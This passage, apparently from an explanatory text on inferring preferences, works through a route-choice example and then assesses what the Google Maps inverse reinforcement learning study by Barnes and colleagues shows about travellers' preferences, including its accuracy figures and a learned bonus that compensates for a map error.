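| 9-minute market route or B | w < 5 | Always |
| 11-minute market route (D) or B | w < 3 | Depends on w |
| 10-minute market route (A) or C | w < 2 | Depends on w |
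| 15-minute market route or B | w < −1 | Never |

If the city is about to open route D, the observer should ask the rider whether she would rather spend 11 minutes crossing the market (D) or 14 on the main road (B). A preference for D puts w between 0 and 3, and a preference for B puts it between 3 and 4.5, so either answer settles the decision. Asking about the 9-minute route would not narrow the range, since every remaining value of w implies the same answer. Stating the times also prevents a mistaken belief about a route's length from affecting her reply.

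If she doesn't answer, the worst-case rule again leads to D, where she would lose at most 1.5 minutes per trip, compared with 3 for B. A few trial rides on D would let her answer from experience. The observer still has to assume that she answers honestly, because her behaviour alone can't show whether a choice reflects what she wants or is a mistake.

### Success on the road

The Google Maps study is a good test of how much field data can establish about preferences. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues represented the world's roads as an MDP with 200 million states, trained on 110 million trips and validated on another 10 million. The 16 to 24% improvement in route quality is in accuracy, which counts only routes that match the traveller's whole route exactly. For driving worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6% of trips, a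 relative gain of about 16%. The 24% is for two-wheelers such as mopeds and scooters, for which there were no worldwide data.

The baseline was demanding because it already combined predicted travel time with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The validation trips also came from different days than the training trips. The study is therefore strong evidence that the learned reward predicts people's routes better than the baseline does, on the same roads and under similar conditions.

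Matching the routes people took is much weaker evidence of what they want, because a model also scores a match when it reproduces a mistake. Barnes and colleagues removed trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual length, but they acknowledge that some learned rewards will still fail to reflect users' true preferences. The trips also came from people who had turn-by-turn navigation switched on. Some of them were presumably following the route on the screen, so the model may have partly learned Google Maps' earlier recommendations.

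The accuracy scores are also little help in deciding which behavioural model is right. In nine test cities, with the most flexible form of reward, Bayesian IRL matched 49.9% of drives, maximum-entropy IRL 50.1% and the researchers' own method 50.3%. Their method assumes that people weigh up all possible routes over the next few road segments and only the best route beyond that. The three methods make different assumptions about how people choose, but their scores differ by less than half a percentage point. The form of the reward made a larger difference, since a simple linear reward matched only 45.5% with the same method.

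Inspecting the reward revealed more. The largest version includes a separate adjustment for every road segment, and Barnes and colleagues examined the largest ones. In Nottingham, the map marked a convenient road as private because of a gate that is never closed. The model had learned a large bonus for that segment, which cancelled the error in the map but did not reflect a preference for driving through the gate. The bonus improves predictions as long as the map is wrong, but if someone corrected the map and left the bonus in place, the planner would favour the road too much.

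Barnes and colleagues trained a separate model for each region, and accuracy dropped when they applied one region's model to another. They interpret the drop as a sign of local preferences, but local map errors or driving conditions could also cause it. In addition, the adjustments for individual road segments cannot carry over to another region, because each one is specific to a particular road.

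Travellers' past trips alone can't show whether the new routes serve them better. For example, an experimenter could find pairs of routes that the old and new rewards rank differently, describe both routes accurately to travellers and let them choose. Asking them again after they had driven both would help to separate a lasting preference from a habit or a false belief about the roads.
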